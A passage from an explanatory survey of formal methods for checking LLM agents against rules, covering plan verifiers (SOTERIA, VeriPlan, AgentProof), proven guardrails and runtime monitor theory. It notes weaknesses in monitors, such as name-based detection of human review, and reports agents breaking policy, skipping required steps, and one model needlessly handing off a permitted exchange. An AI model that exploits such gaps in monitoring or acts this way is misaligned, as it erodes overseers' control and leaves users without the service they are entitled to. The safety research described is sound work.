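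The analysis can also compare two versions of a rule set. Suppose a rule permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited-edition products. An editor adds a second condition to the exception, so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. With *n* for the number of items and *E* for "includes a limited edition", the condition for a discount changes as follows:

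Before: *n* ≥ 50 ∧ ¬*E*

After: *n* ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(*E* ∧ *n* > 200)

The added condition narrows the exception and so widens the permission, even though the new version is longer and looks stricter. An order of 73 limited-edition items, which previously got no discount, now gets one. Cedar Analysis reports that the new rules are "more permissive" for discounts and equivalent for refunds.

An author can use the same comparison to check that the rules meet a requirement. For example, to make sure that no combination of rules allows a transfer above $10,000, the author can write a reference policy that permits all transfers up to that amount and no others. The solver then checks whether the reference policy also permits every transfer that the real rules permit. If it doesn't, the solver returns a transfer that only the real rules permit. This is more reliable than trying sample transfers, which could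 miss a combination of recipient and amount that the rules wrongly allow.

### When no program can analyse the rules

Cedar is easy to analyse partly because it stores nothing between requests. Rules about earlier actions need some memory, and with enough memory even a basic check becomes impossible. Ray examines the problem of checking whether any sequence of actions could break a rule. If none could, the rule forbids nothing, which is almost certainly a mistake.

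Ray proves that this question is undecidable for a language whose rules can use two unbounded counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. This means that no program can answer it correctly for every rule set in the language. Ordinary rules could use such counters, for example one to track how many approvals the agent has received but not yet used, and another to track how many files it has opened but not yet closed.

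The proof turns a computer program into a rule. It uses a very simple kind of computer, the two-counter Minsky machine, which has only three kinds of instruction:

1. Add one to a counter and go to a given instruction.
2. If a counter is zero, go to one instruction; otherwise subtract one and go to another.
3. Halt.

This simple machine can carry out any computation. It can store several numbers in one counter, for example *a* and *b* as 2<sup>*a*</sup>3<sup>*b*</sup>. To add one to *a*, it doubles this value by repeatedly subtracting one from the first counter and adding two to the second.

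Now imagine a rule that works as follows. Each time the agent takes an action called `tick`, the monitor carries out the next instruction of the program, using the rule's two counters. If it reaches "halt", the action is a breach. An agent that keeps ticking will therefore commit a breach if the program eventually halts, and never otherwise:

the rule can be broken ⇔ the program halts

No tool can always tell whether a rule can be broken, because such a tool could also tell whether any program halts, which is known to be impossible.

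A monitor can still enforce the rule. When the agent requests a `tick`, the monitor only has to work out one instruction and block the action if it leads to "halt". Only a question about all possible futures is undecidable. A program can also still analyse some rules in the language. If both counters had a fixed maximum, for instance, there would be finitely many situations and the program could check them all.

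Ray also describes a restricted language in which a program can always answer the question. Counters can only go up, and rules can compare them only with fixed numbers. Each recipient can have a separate counter, but one recipient's counter cannot affect another's. This language can express P2, the daily cap on transfers to each recipient, and P3, the ban on sending anything after revocation. P3 needs only a record of whether the user has revoked access. P2 needs a counter for each combination of recipient and day, so no counter has to be reset at midnight, but a trusted clock has to supply the day.

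Two simplifications reduce the infinitely many possible traces to a finite search:

- **Large totals are interchangeable.** With a cap of $1,000 in whole dollars, a total of $1,001 and a total of $5,000 have the same consequences, because a total over the cap never falls back below it. The analysis can replace a total *n* with min(*n*, 1,001), which leaves 1,002 values.
- **One recipient is enough.** If some trace breaks the cap for one recipient, removing the transfers to everyone else leaves a shorter trace that still breaks it. The analysis therefore needs to follow only one recipient, even if the assistant pays thousands.

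The number of situations can still grow exponentially with the length of the rules. But a search has to store only the current situation and the number of steps taken, so the memory it needs grows only polynomially, which puts the problem in the complexity class PSPACE. The search may still take exponential time.

The restrictions are easy to break by accident. Suppose one counter records files opened and another records files closed. Neither ever goes down, but the difference between them can, and a rule that tests whether they are equal tests whether that difference is zero. Allowing rules to compare counters therefore reintroduces the kind of counter that makes the question undecidable.

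### Matching the intention

A solver cannot show that the rules match what their author wanted. It can compare them with other rules, or with general expectations such as "every rule should apply to something". If the author types a transfer cap of 10000 instead of 1000, the rule still applies to some transfers, conflicts with no other rule and can be broken, so it passes every such check. Comparing it with a reference policy that has the right cap would expose the error, but the author could make the same mistake in the reference policy.

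AutoCedar derives checks from the approved requirements and returns a policy only after it passes all of them. In the test with 200 known answers, it completed 197 policies, but 19 of them (nearly 10%) permitted different requests from the correct policy because the approved requirements were wrong.

Sometimes there is no definite intention to match. Whoever wrote P3 may never have considered whether "send nothing further" covers money. A model that translates the rule has to choose an answer, and that person may not realise there was a choice.

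Specific cases can help because people can judge them without reading any logic. A shop manager may not notice what the longer exception does, but can easily decide whether an order of 73 limited-edition items should get a discount. Whoever wrote P3 can decide whether a transfer one minute after revocation should go through. A solver can supply such cases wherever two versions of a rule disagree, but it cannot reveal a misunderstanding that every version shares.

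## How is a planned sequence of actions checked before it runs?

A monitor that checks one call at a time can intervene too late. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to replace one booking with another. The agent cancels the old booking, which the rules allow, and then tries to book the new flight with two travel certificates, although the rules allow only one per booking. The monitor blocks the new booking, which leaves the customer without a flight even though the agent has broken no rule. A program that checked the whole plan first would have found the problem before the agent canceled the old booking.

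### Rules over a fixed list of actions

The simplest plan is a fixed list of actions. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 13 express their rules in temporal logic, more than use any other formalism. Temporal logic adds operators about time to ordinary logic. For a plan of *n* actions, three are enough here:

- G φ ("always φ") is true at step *i* if φ is true at every step from *i* to *n*.
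- F φ ("eventually φ") is true at step *i* if φ is true at step *i* or at a later one.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true at step *i* if ψ is true at some step *j* ≥ *i*, and φ is true at every step from *i* up to but not including *j*.

A plan satisfies a rule if the rule is true at step 1. A ban on wiping disks is G ¬wipe. To require a check before any cancellation, an author might write ¬cancel U check. The plan "look up, cancel, check" breaks this rule, because the cancellation comes before the check. But the formula is too strict. "Until" requires the check to happen at some point, so a plan that only looks up a reservation breaks the rule as well. The author has to allow for plans that never cancel:

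(¬cancel U check) ∨ G ¬cancel

Because a plan has a last step, a program can also give a definite answer about rules that require something to happen eventually. For example, the rule G(write → F read) requires a read after every write. While an agent is running, a missing read may still come, but in a plan, F ("eventually") means "before the plan ends". The plan "write, read, write" breaks the rule because no read follows the second write.

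*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of checking to everyday planning, such as cooking for a dinner party. GPT-4 writes a plan and translates the user's rules into temporal logic. The user confirms an English version of each rule. A model checker, a program that examines every state a system can reach, then tests the plan against the rules. If the plan breaks any, GPT-4 receives a list of them and tries again, up to three attempts in all.

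One of VeriPlan's templates shows how a formula can differ from the rule it is meant to express. The rule is that nobody may brown the meatballs before mixing the ingredients, and the template has the form G(¬brown U mix). The outer G applies the condition at every step, including the browning step. Read literally, the formula permits browning only during mixing, so it rejects the sensible plan of mixing first and browning afterwards. Users might not notice the error, because they confirm the English version.

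A failed check also doesn't prove that the rules are impossible to satisfy, because VeriPlan tests the plans that GPT-4 suggests but does not search for a valid one. In another of its scenarios, a counsellor has to escort three relatives to a different room, one at a time. The second relative may not be left alone with either of the others. GPT-4's first attempts fail, and the user relaxes a rule so that the counsellor can take two people at once. That was unnecessary, because the task is the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle, which the counsellor can solve in seven trips by bringing the second relative back once.

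VeriPlan lets users relax a rule by moving a slider. It then checks the plan against a sample of the rules, and more relaxed rules are less likely to be in the sample. This is reasonable for preferences, such as what to have for dinner, but a prohibition has to stay at full strictness. In a study by Lee and colleagues, 12 participants rated the output, usability and their own satisfaction more highly with these features. The questionnaires did not measure how often the plans broke rules.

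Other systems use logic without proving anything. Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, check plans for household robots. Their system translates the task into a formula, but passes on only the names of the facts in it and drops the operators. A language model then looks at each action along with its neighbours and decides whether to keep it, move it, delete it or add a missing step. For making tea, the formula is

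F heat_water ∧ F add_tea ∧ F serve

A plan that served the tea before heating the water would satisfy it.

Removing the translation into logic raised the number of ordering errors per plan only from 9.47 to 9.80, while removing the language model's review raised it to 16.48. The review barely reduced omissions, though. Corrected plans lacked 10.17 necessary actions on average, compared with 10.28 before correction. This is a serious weakness for safety, since a missing step is often what makes a plan dangerous.

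### Plans with branches

When a plan branches, the checker has to consider every branch. SOTERIA, by He and colleagues, is designed for such plans, which a language model writes as graphs of states joined by tool calls. A step's *guard* is the condition that must hold before the step runs. Some final states mean the agent has completed the task, and others mean it has stopped because it could not safely continue.

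The verifier follows their plan for cancelling an airline booking like this:

| State | What the plan does there | What the verifier knows on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | Gets the reservation | The reservation number is valid |
| CHECK_AGE | Computes the hours since booking | Also, the reservation's details fit the lookup tool's contract |
| CHECK_RULES | Goes to DO_CANCEL if hours ≤ 24, otherwise to NOT_PERMITTED | Also, the number of hours fits its tool's contract |
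| DO_CANCEL | Cancels the reservation | Also, hours ≤ 24 |
| DONE | Ends with the task completed | Also, the result fits the cancellation tool's contract |
| NOT_PERMITTED | Ends without cancelling | As at CHECK_RULES, and hours > 24 |

The verifier works out the last column without running any tool. It can't know how old the booking will turn out to be, so it carries forward a formula Σ(*s*) that covers every situation in which the plan could reach state *s*. When the plan moves from *s* to *s′* by a tool call with guard *g*, the new formula is

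Σ(*s′*) = Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ∧ *Q*

where *Q* is the part of the tool's contract that describes the result. If several steps lead to the same state, the verifier joins their formulas with "or".

SOTERIA uses these formulas for three checks:

1. Each call must meet the conditions in its tool's contract. If *P* is what must hold before the call, the verifier has to prove Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ⇒ *P*.
2. The plan must have no dead ends. Every state before the end must be reachable, and in every possible situation at least one guard must be true: Σ(*s*) ⇒ *g*<sub>1</sub> ∨ … ∨ *g<sub>n</sub>*. If the guards at CHECK_RULES were "less than 24" and "more than 24", the plan would get stuck on a booking exactly 24 hours old.
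3. Every path through the plan must obey every rule.

A program called Dafny, which proves statements about software automatically, carries out the proofs.

### Finding the missing check

The airline's rules require checking whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. The cancellation plan has no dead ends, but it includes no step for this check.

To detect this, the verifier keeps an imaginary log for each tool that a rule mentions. Each entry contains the step number, arguments and result of one call. The rule becomes the statement that for every entry in the cancellation log, the flight-check log contains an earlier entry for the same reservation with the result "true", meaning that no flight has been flown. The verifier tests this statement at every final state. At DONE, the cancellation log has one entry and the flight-check log is empty, so the statement is false. SOTERIA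 rejects the plan and tells the language model which rule the plan broke.

To repair the plan, we must add a call to the flight check and then branch again, so that the plan cancels only if the result is "true". The call alone is not enough because the verifier also covers the case where the check returns "false".

The verifier also tracks which tool outputs went into each variable, so it can test a rule that the refund amount must come from a reservation lookup. A plan that hard-codes a $200 refund fails because that amount does not come from any tool.

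These checks catch forbidden cancellations but not needless refusals. The full airline policy also allows a cancellation if the passenger has a business-class ticket or insurance, or if the airline cancelled the flight. If the plan includes only the 24-hour limit, the agent will turn away a business-class passenger who is entitled to cancel. The checks miss this refusal because no rule requires the agent to cancel.

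A longer plan gives the language model more chances to leave something out. SOTERIA therefore has a library of *sub-plans*, each covering one standard procedure, such as a cancellation or a refund. The verifier checks each sub-plan once. A larger plan can then use it like a tool, and the verifier needs only the sub-plan's contract. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, sub-plans reduced the median plan from 11 states to 8. SOTERIA verified the plan in 65 of 68 planning turns with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them. The share of plans that passed at the first attempt rose from 23.3% to 48.5%.

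### Duties that come later

A plan can also secure duties that a monitor cannot enforce by blocking actions, because it can include the later action from the start. One of the rules that He and colleagues tested requires an agent to read back every file it writes, to confirm the contents:

∀*c* : Write. ∃*c′* : Read. *c* ≺ *c′* ∧ *c′*.path = *c*.path

Each write must be followed by a read of the same file. The verifier rejects any plan with a path that ends before that read.

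Agents often skip such steps when nothing makes them plan ahead. In one task, an agent running Gemini 3 Flash without a guardrail made only two calls, one to fetch a list of experiments and one to write a results file. It never read the file back. A monitor could have blocked the write, because another rule requires the agent to read the file or list a folder before writing, but it could not have made the agent read the file back afterwards.

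The proof applies to the plan, so it guarantees the read only if the agent follows the plan to the end. By default, SOTERIA shows the agent the remaining steps but lets it choose other calls, and it checks for unfulfilled duties when the task ends. In strict mode, the agent may make only the calls that the plan provides for at that point. The plan then acts as an allowlist and, like other allowlists, blocks some harmless calls. For example, if a customer who is cancelling one reservation also asks about another, strict mode blocks the lookup. Neither mode can make a read succeed if the file system has failed.

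### How SOTERIA performed

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks: 50 in airline customer service, 114 in retail customer service, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files, documents and a command line. They used four models and compared SOTERIA with four alternatives. One was an agent with no guardrail, which received the policy only as text. The others were AgentSpec; NeMo Guardrails, in which a language model judges each call; and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which checks conditions while the agent runs.

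SOTERIA's conformance was 100% for every model on every benchmark. The highest figure for any alternative was 93.0%. SOTERIA also had the highest safe success rate in all 12 comparisons:

| Model | Airline: SOTERIA, best alternative | Retail: SOTERIA, best alternative | Toolathlon: SOTERIA, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0%, 50.0% | 35.1%, 20.2% | 11.6%, 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0%, 36.0% | 45.6%, 38.6% | 16.3%, 2.3% |
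| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0%, 30.0% | 56.1%, 31.6% | 9.3%, 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0%, 56.0% | 90.4%, 46.5% | 18.6%, 11.6% |

The agent with no guardrail was the best alternative, or tied for best, in eight of the 12 comparisons. Blocking calls without offering a way forward often caused as many failures as it prevented.

The plan helped partly by making agents less hesitant to act. In one retail task, Claude Opus 4.6 without a guardrail made 11 calls to identify the customer, find the order and look up the product, then handed the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. The same model completed the exchange when a plan listed it as the next step. On Toolathlon, however, SOTERIA's caution reduced task completion. Opus finished 30.2% of those tasks without a guardrail, though it broke rules in most of them, and 18.6% with SOTERIA.

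Plan checking was not what brought conformance to 100%. The researchers added SOTERIA's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance, safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance, safe success |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked plan | 74%, 44% | 54%, 32% |
| With plan checking | 80%, 46% | 56%, 32% |
| With sub-plans as well | 80%, 50% | 58%, 38% |
| With the monitor as well | 100%, 60% | 100%, 62% |

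Checking the plans raised conformance by only 6 and 2 percentage points, while the monitor added 20 and 42. With GPT-5.4-mini, nearly all plans passed verification once sub-plans were available, yet the agent still broke a rule in one out of five tasks. Most of those breaches probably happened because the agent departed from a sound plan. SOTERIA also relies on the monitor when verification fails. After eight unsuccessful retries, it goes ahead with the best partly verified plan and warns the agent about the rules it could not prove the plan follows.

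The 100% figure measures obedience to the same rules that the monitor enforced, so breaking a rule that nobody wrote down would not lower it. Formalising the rules, 98 in all, took a few hours per benchmark. A language model drafted them, and the researchers checked them against the policy clause by clause. The researchers also corrected some faulty rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, whereas deployers would have to make such corrections after the agent had started work.

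The advantage in successful tasks is also less certain than it appears in the table, because each figure comes from a single run. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight. SOTERIA's success rate averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec's 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. SOTERIA's conformance stayed at 100% in all five runs, while AgentSpec's averaged 91.2%.

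Planning also costs money. In the customer service tests, SOTERIA made a new plan at each turn of the conversation and cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much per task as an agent with no guardrail. For Claude Opus 4.6 on the airline tasks, the cost rose from $0.32 to $0.80 per task. Toolathlon tasks needed only one plan each, and SOTERIA was cheaper than the unguarded agent with all four models.

### Checking a workflow once

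SOTERIA checks a new plan for every task. Many developers instead fix the agent's workflow in advance, as a graph of steps such as "classify the email", "draft a reply" and "send". A program can check that graph once, before deployment. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts such graphs automatically from four popular toolkits for building agents: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK.

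AgentProof first looks for faults in the graph's structure, such as a step with no exit. In one email workflow, the developer forgot to connect the step that drafts ordinary emails to the step that sends them, so those emails would have stopped there without an error message. Testing would find this fault only if somebody tried an ordinary email, but AgentProof reports the path that leads to the dead end.

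To test a rule about order, AgentProof converts it into an automaton, a small machine that changes state as events occur. The rule "a human review must follow every draft" becomes a machine with three states:

- It starts in "idle" and moves to "waiting" when the agent drafts an email.
- A review returns it from "waiting" to "idle".
- A second draft while it is "waiting" moves it to "violated", where it stays.

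AgentProof then searches all reachable pairs of a workflow step and a machine state. If any of these pairs has the machine state "violated", some path through the workflow breaks the rule. A workflow with |*V*| steps and a machine with |*Q*| states give at most |*V*| × |*Q*| pairs, so the search is fast even when loops make the number of paths infinite.

However, this machine does not fully enforce the rule as written in English. If a workflow drafts one email, sends it without a review and then finishes, the machine ends in "waiting", which does not count as a violation. SOTERIA would catch the omission, because it checks for unfulfilled duties at every final state. Another of AgentProof's sample rules requires an approval between each deployment of new software and the next, so it permits an unapproved first deployment.

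AgentProof has a separate check that is better suited to approvals. It deletes every human step from the graph and tests whether the agent can still reach a sensitive tool. If it can, some path to that tool bypasses the human steps. In LangGraph workflows, AgentProof identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it would miss a step called "manager_approval" and could treat "humanize_reply" as a human review.

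Xavier and colleagues tested AgentProof on 18 workflows they had written themselves. It found all the structural faults they had planted, which were in five of the workflows. It also reported that ten workflows had no human step, though some of those may not have needed one. These results show that the checks work, but not how common such faults are in practice. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph of 5,000 steps.

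AgentProof ignores the conditions on branches, so it can raise false alarms about paths that no run could take. SOTERIA avoids many of these by carrying the conditions forward. But AgentProof needs no tool contracts, and developers can run it on existing workflows.

### Proving the rule program correct

Checking can also be directed at the program that applies the rules. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, start with a request in ordinary language. A language model writes a Python function that decides whether to allow an action, together with a formal statement of what the function must guarantee. For Ray's rule P1, against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, the function might be:

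```
def allow(approved: bool, personal: bool) -> bool:
    return approved or not personal
```

The guarantee would be

¬approved ∧ personal ⇒ ¬result

VeriGuard asks the user about ambiguities in the request, runs automatically generated tests on the code, and then attempts a proof using Nagini, a verifier for Python. Unlike a test, the proof covers every possible input. If the proof fails, the language model revises the code. Once the proof succeeds, the code becomes part of a monitor.

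The proof does not cover whether the function's inputs are true. While the agent runs, another language model reads the agent's text and fills in the values of `approved` and `personal`. If it misses a home address in an email, the function will return the wrong verdict even though it works as proven. A language model also wrote the guarantee, so a misunderstanding at that stage may end up in both the guarantee and the code that has to satisfy it.

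VeriGuard performed well in tests, but formal verification contributed little to the results. On a benchmark of four kinds of attack, 51.9% of attacks succeeded against undefended agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the agents completed 42.1% of their tasks. With VeriGuard, no attack succeeded and the agents completed 63.3% of their tasks. A simpler guardrail, in which a language model judged each action directly, also stopped every attack, but the agents completed only 40.2% of their tasks. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's parts one by one, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. Formal verification may still protect against inputs that the benchmark does not contain.

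On a second benchmark, with rules about which users may do what on the web, VeriGuard blocked 99 to 100% of forbidden requests. Between 5 and 9% of the requests it blocked should have been allowed.

### When the plan changes or a contract is wrong

Many agents have no complete plan to check before they run, because they choose each step only after seeing the result of the last. Dantas and colleagues count 15 studies that check before execution, most of which require a finite workflow fixed in advance. AgentProof would have almost nothing to analyse in an agent like Codex, which alternates between a language model and a shell. The agent's graph would be a simple loop in which any command can follow any other. Some toolkits also let an agent change its workflow during a run, after which the earlier check no longer applies.

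SOTERIA partly solves this problem by planning again whenever the user replies. Its plans can branch on facts unknown in advance, and they can let a language model make a decision if its answer passes a test. For example, the model may choose among flights as long as each has enough seats. A plan can also apply the same procedure to each item in a list, but it cannot loop back to an earlier state, so it cannot directly express "keep checking until the payment clears".

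The proofs also depend on the tool contracts. SOTERIA compares each result with the contract during the run and aborts the task if they disagree. This catches a cancellation tool that returns a reservation still marked as active, but it would not catch a payment tool that charges the customer twice and returns one valid confirmation number, because nothing in that result contradicts the contract. A contract that leaves out a side effect can therefore let a harmful plan pass every check before and during the run.

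### How reliable are the published results?

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies, including AgentProof, VeriGuard, VeriPlan and VerifyLLM, and assessed how much confidence the field's findings deserve. They selected the studies from 71 distinct records, which they found by searching six databases in May 2026.

One reviewer selected the original studies, which increases the risk of mistakes. In September, three of the authors repeated the search and independently judged the 37 records it returned. They agreed on 32, and scored 0.81 on a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But the second search returned only 13 of the original 38 studies, and it found ten eligible studies that the first had missed. The review is therefore a useful sample of the field rather than a complete list.

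Dantas and colleagues rated the risk of bias as low in 6 studies, moderate in 14 and high in 12. The other 6 made no claim that could be rated. Common problems were narrow tests, a lack of independent replication and the use of language models as judges without known correct answers.

They then graded the evidence for nine of the field's main claims with GRADE, a medical system with four levels of certainty. Seven claims received the lowest rating, "very low", and two received "moderate". A very low rating means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of the seven claims rests on only one or two studies in narrow domains.

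These ratings apply to measured results, such as how often a system prevents unsafe actions. They don't weaken a mathematical proof that, if the contracts are accurate, a particular plan obeys a particular rule. SOTERIA is too recent to be in the review, but the same caution applies to its success rates, which come from one research group and three benchmarks.

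## Which prohibitions can a monitor enforce while the agent runs?

In the tests of SOTERIA, the monitor prevented far more breaches than plan checking did, because it examined every call just before the call ran and could refuse it. But there are rules that no monitor can enforce, even if it can examine and refuse every call.

### A monitor as an automaton

Schneider describes a monitor as an automaton that reads each step a program is about to take. If the automaton has a transition for that step from its current state, the step goes ahead and the state changes. If it has none, the monitor intervenes. The rule against sending a message after reading a file needs only two states, "nothing read yet" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending.

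When a rule involves quantities, variables can hold the state. For P2, the daily limit on transfers to each recipient, with a cap of $1,000, the transitions might be:

```
transfer(to, amount)
    when amount > 0 and spent[to, today] + amount <= 1000
    then spent[to, today] := spent[to, today] + amount

any other tool
    then change nothing
```

The automaton refuses any action that matches neither entry, so without the second entry it would block every email. Suppose the agent requests four transfers to one recipient on the same day:

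| Request | Total if it goes ahead | Verdict | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $400 | Allow | $400 |
| $500 | $900 | Allow | $900 |
| $200 | $1,100 | Refuse | $900 |
| $100 | $1,000 | Allow | $1,000 |

Transfers of $400, $500 and $200 would together form a bad prefix, so the monitor refuses the third. Because the refused transfer never happens, it doesn't count towards the total, and the $100 transfer is still allowed. Without the condition `amount > 0`, a request to transfer −$500 would lower the recorded total even if the bank then rejected it, and the agent could exceed the limit.

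An author can write a separate automaton for each rule, and the monitor can let an action through only if every automaton allows it. Schneider shows that this combination enforces all the rules. However, the automata should change state only after all of them have allowed the action. Otherwise, the P2 automaton could add a transfer to its total before the P3 automaton blocks that transfer because the user has revoked access, and the total would include a transfer that never happened.

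### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

The monitors in Schneider's theory respond to a forbidden step by ending the run. In the example, the run would end at the request for $200, and the agent would never reach the transfer of $100. Schneider proved in 2000 that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. The proof follows from what a monitor can observe, which is one run, up to the present:

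- It has to judge each run on its own, so it cannot enforce a rule that compares runs. Whether an email reveals something about a salary, for instance, depends on whether the email would have been different had the salary been different.
- It has to reject a trace that is unacceptable so far, even if later steps could put things right, because the run might end before they happen.
- If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

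A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property, because every violation shows at a definite point and nothing afterwards can repair it.

The converse is false, because such a monitor cannot enforce some safety properties. One example is Schneider's rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource, since time keeps passing after the program is halted. If the limit is measured in program steps instead of seconds, halting the program prevents the violation, because no further steps occur.

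A deployer can sometimes get around these limits with a stricter rule, because any monitor that enforces the stricter rule also enforces the original one. For example, nobody can tell from a single run whether an email depends on a file's contents, but banning all messages after the file is read prevents leaks by message. The ban also blocks messages unrelated to the file.

### Holding actions back

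A monitor can enforce more prohibitions if it can postpone actions. *Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) models monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf. By doing both, a monitor can hold an action back and release it later.

An edit automaton can enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, even though this rule is not a safety property. When the program attempts a payment, the automaton holds it and lets the program continue. When the program attempts the confirmation, the automaton releases the payment and then the confirmation. If the program never attempts the confirmation, the automaton never releases the payment.

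The original theory assumed that every program eventually ends. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, by the same researchers, drops this assumption and shows that edit automata can enforce infinite renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings do. These properties include every safety property and some liveness properties. The construction also requires that a program can compute whether a finite run satisfies the property, and that a run in which nothing happens satisfies it, because no monitor can enforce a property that the empty run violates.

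The payment rule belongs to this class if one confirmation covers all earlier payments, but not if each payment needs its own. In that case, payments can overlap forever: pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, and so on. Every payment eventually gets its confirmation, but at least one is always still waiting. An automaton that has to preserve the order of the actions can therefore never safely release them.

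Holding actions back works well for databases, which can collect changes and commit them together. It is harder with an agent, which usually needs the result of one call before choosing the next. For example, an agent cannot write a confirmation that quotes a payment's reference number while the monitor is holding the payment. Sometimes the service can provide the delay itself, as Railway does by waiting 48 hours before it deletes a volume.

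### When an action cannot be taken back

Many tools offer no such delay, and no monitor can withdraw an email after it is sent. Ray therefore studies a *gate*, a monitor that must decide on each action before it takes effect. The gate can allow the action, block it or substitute another. It bases its decision on the actions executed so far, the requested action, and the answers to a fixed list of predicates. The theorem assumes these answers are correct, which is doubtful when a language model supplies them.

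Ray sets two conditions for enforcement:

- *Soundness*: whatever the agent requests, the executed actions satisfy the policy.
- *Transparency*: if the agent's requests satisfy the policy, the gate allows each one unchanged, at the moment the agent makes it.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. A gate that blocks everything is sound for P2, and a gate that allows everything is transparent. For a policy *P* that at least one trace satisfies, Ray's result is:

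a gate can enforce *P* ⇔ *P* is a safety property, and a program can decide whether any given finite trace is a bad prefix

Ray also proves a version for gates with limited memory, such as a few registers and a set of counters. In this version, the gate must have enough memory to recognise the bad prefixes, as it does for both P2 and P3.

One direction of the proof constructs the gate, which runs the program that recognises bad prefixes and blocks any action that would complete one. The gate is sound because a run can violate a safety property only through a bad prefix, and the executed trace never contains one. It is also transparent, because a compliant run contains no bad prefix, so the gate blocks nothing in it.

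For the other direction, suppose that a gate enforces *P* but *P* is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace *x* violates *P* even though none of its finite beginnings is a bad prefix. For every step *t*, there is therefore a compliant trace *z<sub>t</sub>* that matches *x* up to and including step *t*. Now let the agent request the actions of *x* one by one:

1. At step *t*, the gate has the same history and the same request as it would have in *z<sub>t</sub>*.
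2. Transparency requires the gate to allow that request in *z<sub>t</sub>*.
3. The gate cannot tell the two traces apart, so it allows the request in *x* as well.

This is true at every step, so the gate lets all of *x* through and is not sound. *P* must therefore be a safety property. We can also use the gate as the program that recognises bad prefixes, by feeding it a finite trace and checking whether it blocks or changes anything. Because the gate is transparent, it leaves alone any trace that could still turn out compliant, and because it is sound, it intervenes in every bad prefix.

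In the payment example, *x* is a payment followed by nothing. For any *t*, a compliant trace could begin the same way and end with a confirmation, so a transparent gate has to allow the payment. If the confirmation never comes, the gate cannot get the money back. An edit automaton avoids this problem only because it can delay the payment.

The proof requires soundness to mean that the whole executed trace satisfies the policy. Ray's formal definition requires only that no bad prefix occurs. The policy "Every payment is eventually confirmed" has no bad prefixes, so a gate that allowed everything would count as enforcing it under Ray's definition, which contradicts the theorem. The stronger definition removes this contradiction. It doesn't affect P2 or P3, because the two definitions agree on infinite traces for safety properties.

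The gate cannot enforce more policies by substituting actions. If it replaces the payment with something else, it has altered a request that might have been compliant, and if it substitutes an equivalent payment, the money is still spent. Random decisions don't help either, because to be transparent with certainty, the gate must allow each step of *x* with probability one, so it allows all of *x* with probability one.

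A deployer can change the rule or the tools. If the confirmation does not depend on the payment's result, the rule can require it first, and "no payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property. If the bank can reserve money and release it later, the monitor can block the release until the agent has confirmed. Schneider's example of a seller who, once paid, may do nothing except deliver the service suggests another option. Under a similar rule, the monitor would block everything the agent tried after a payment except the confirmation. The agent could still stop without confirming.

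### Steering the model towards a permitted call

A gate that blocks a call leaves the agent to find another. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a monitor that intervenes while the model is producing the call. Its rules concern order, such as "before this call, that call must have happened". In a shop's customer service system, the agent must identify a customer before it opens an order. In simplified notation, the rule reads:

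```
before get_order_details(o)
    require an earlier call f to find_user_id_by_email
    where f found a user
      and output(f) == state(owner of o)
```

The rule requires every call that opens an order *o* to come after a call *f* that found the user who owns *o*. The trace might not contain the owner's name, so `state` looks it up in the shop's database.

Agent-C translates the rules into a formula Ψ of first-order logic, and the trace, including the proposed call, into a formula *T*. It then asks a solver called Z3 whether

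*T* ∧ Ψ

can be true for some continuation of the trace. If no continuation works, the call would complete a bad prefix. With an open-weight model, Agent-C deletes the forbidden call back to the tool's name and has the model write another, while making the rejected one less likely. It cannot do this with models behind a company's interface, because it lacks access to their probabilities, so it discards the call and prompts the model again. If the attempts run out, the agent receives an error message and no forbidden call runs. The same happens if the solver fails to find an answer, because Agent-C accepts a call only when the solver confirms that a compliant continuation exists.

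In one test, a customer demands a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid by credit card. The policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions and still tried to send the money to PayPal. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human. The formal rule is looser than the policy. It accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", so the refund tool would have to check that the card exists and belongs to the customer.

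Agent-C also has rules that require one call to be followed later by another. For example, the agent must close every file it opens. Such a rule never blocks a call, because the agent could always close the file later. If the agent tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C ends the run in an error state. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally obeys the rules. The proof does not cover runs that end in an error, where the file may stay open.

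The researchers tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks:

| Model and tasks | Conformance: no guardrail, Agent-C | Safe success rate: no guardrail, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7%, 100% | 25.5%, 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3%, 100% | 17.3%, 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0%, 100% | 76.5%, 80.5% |
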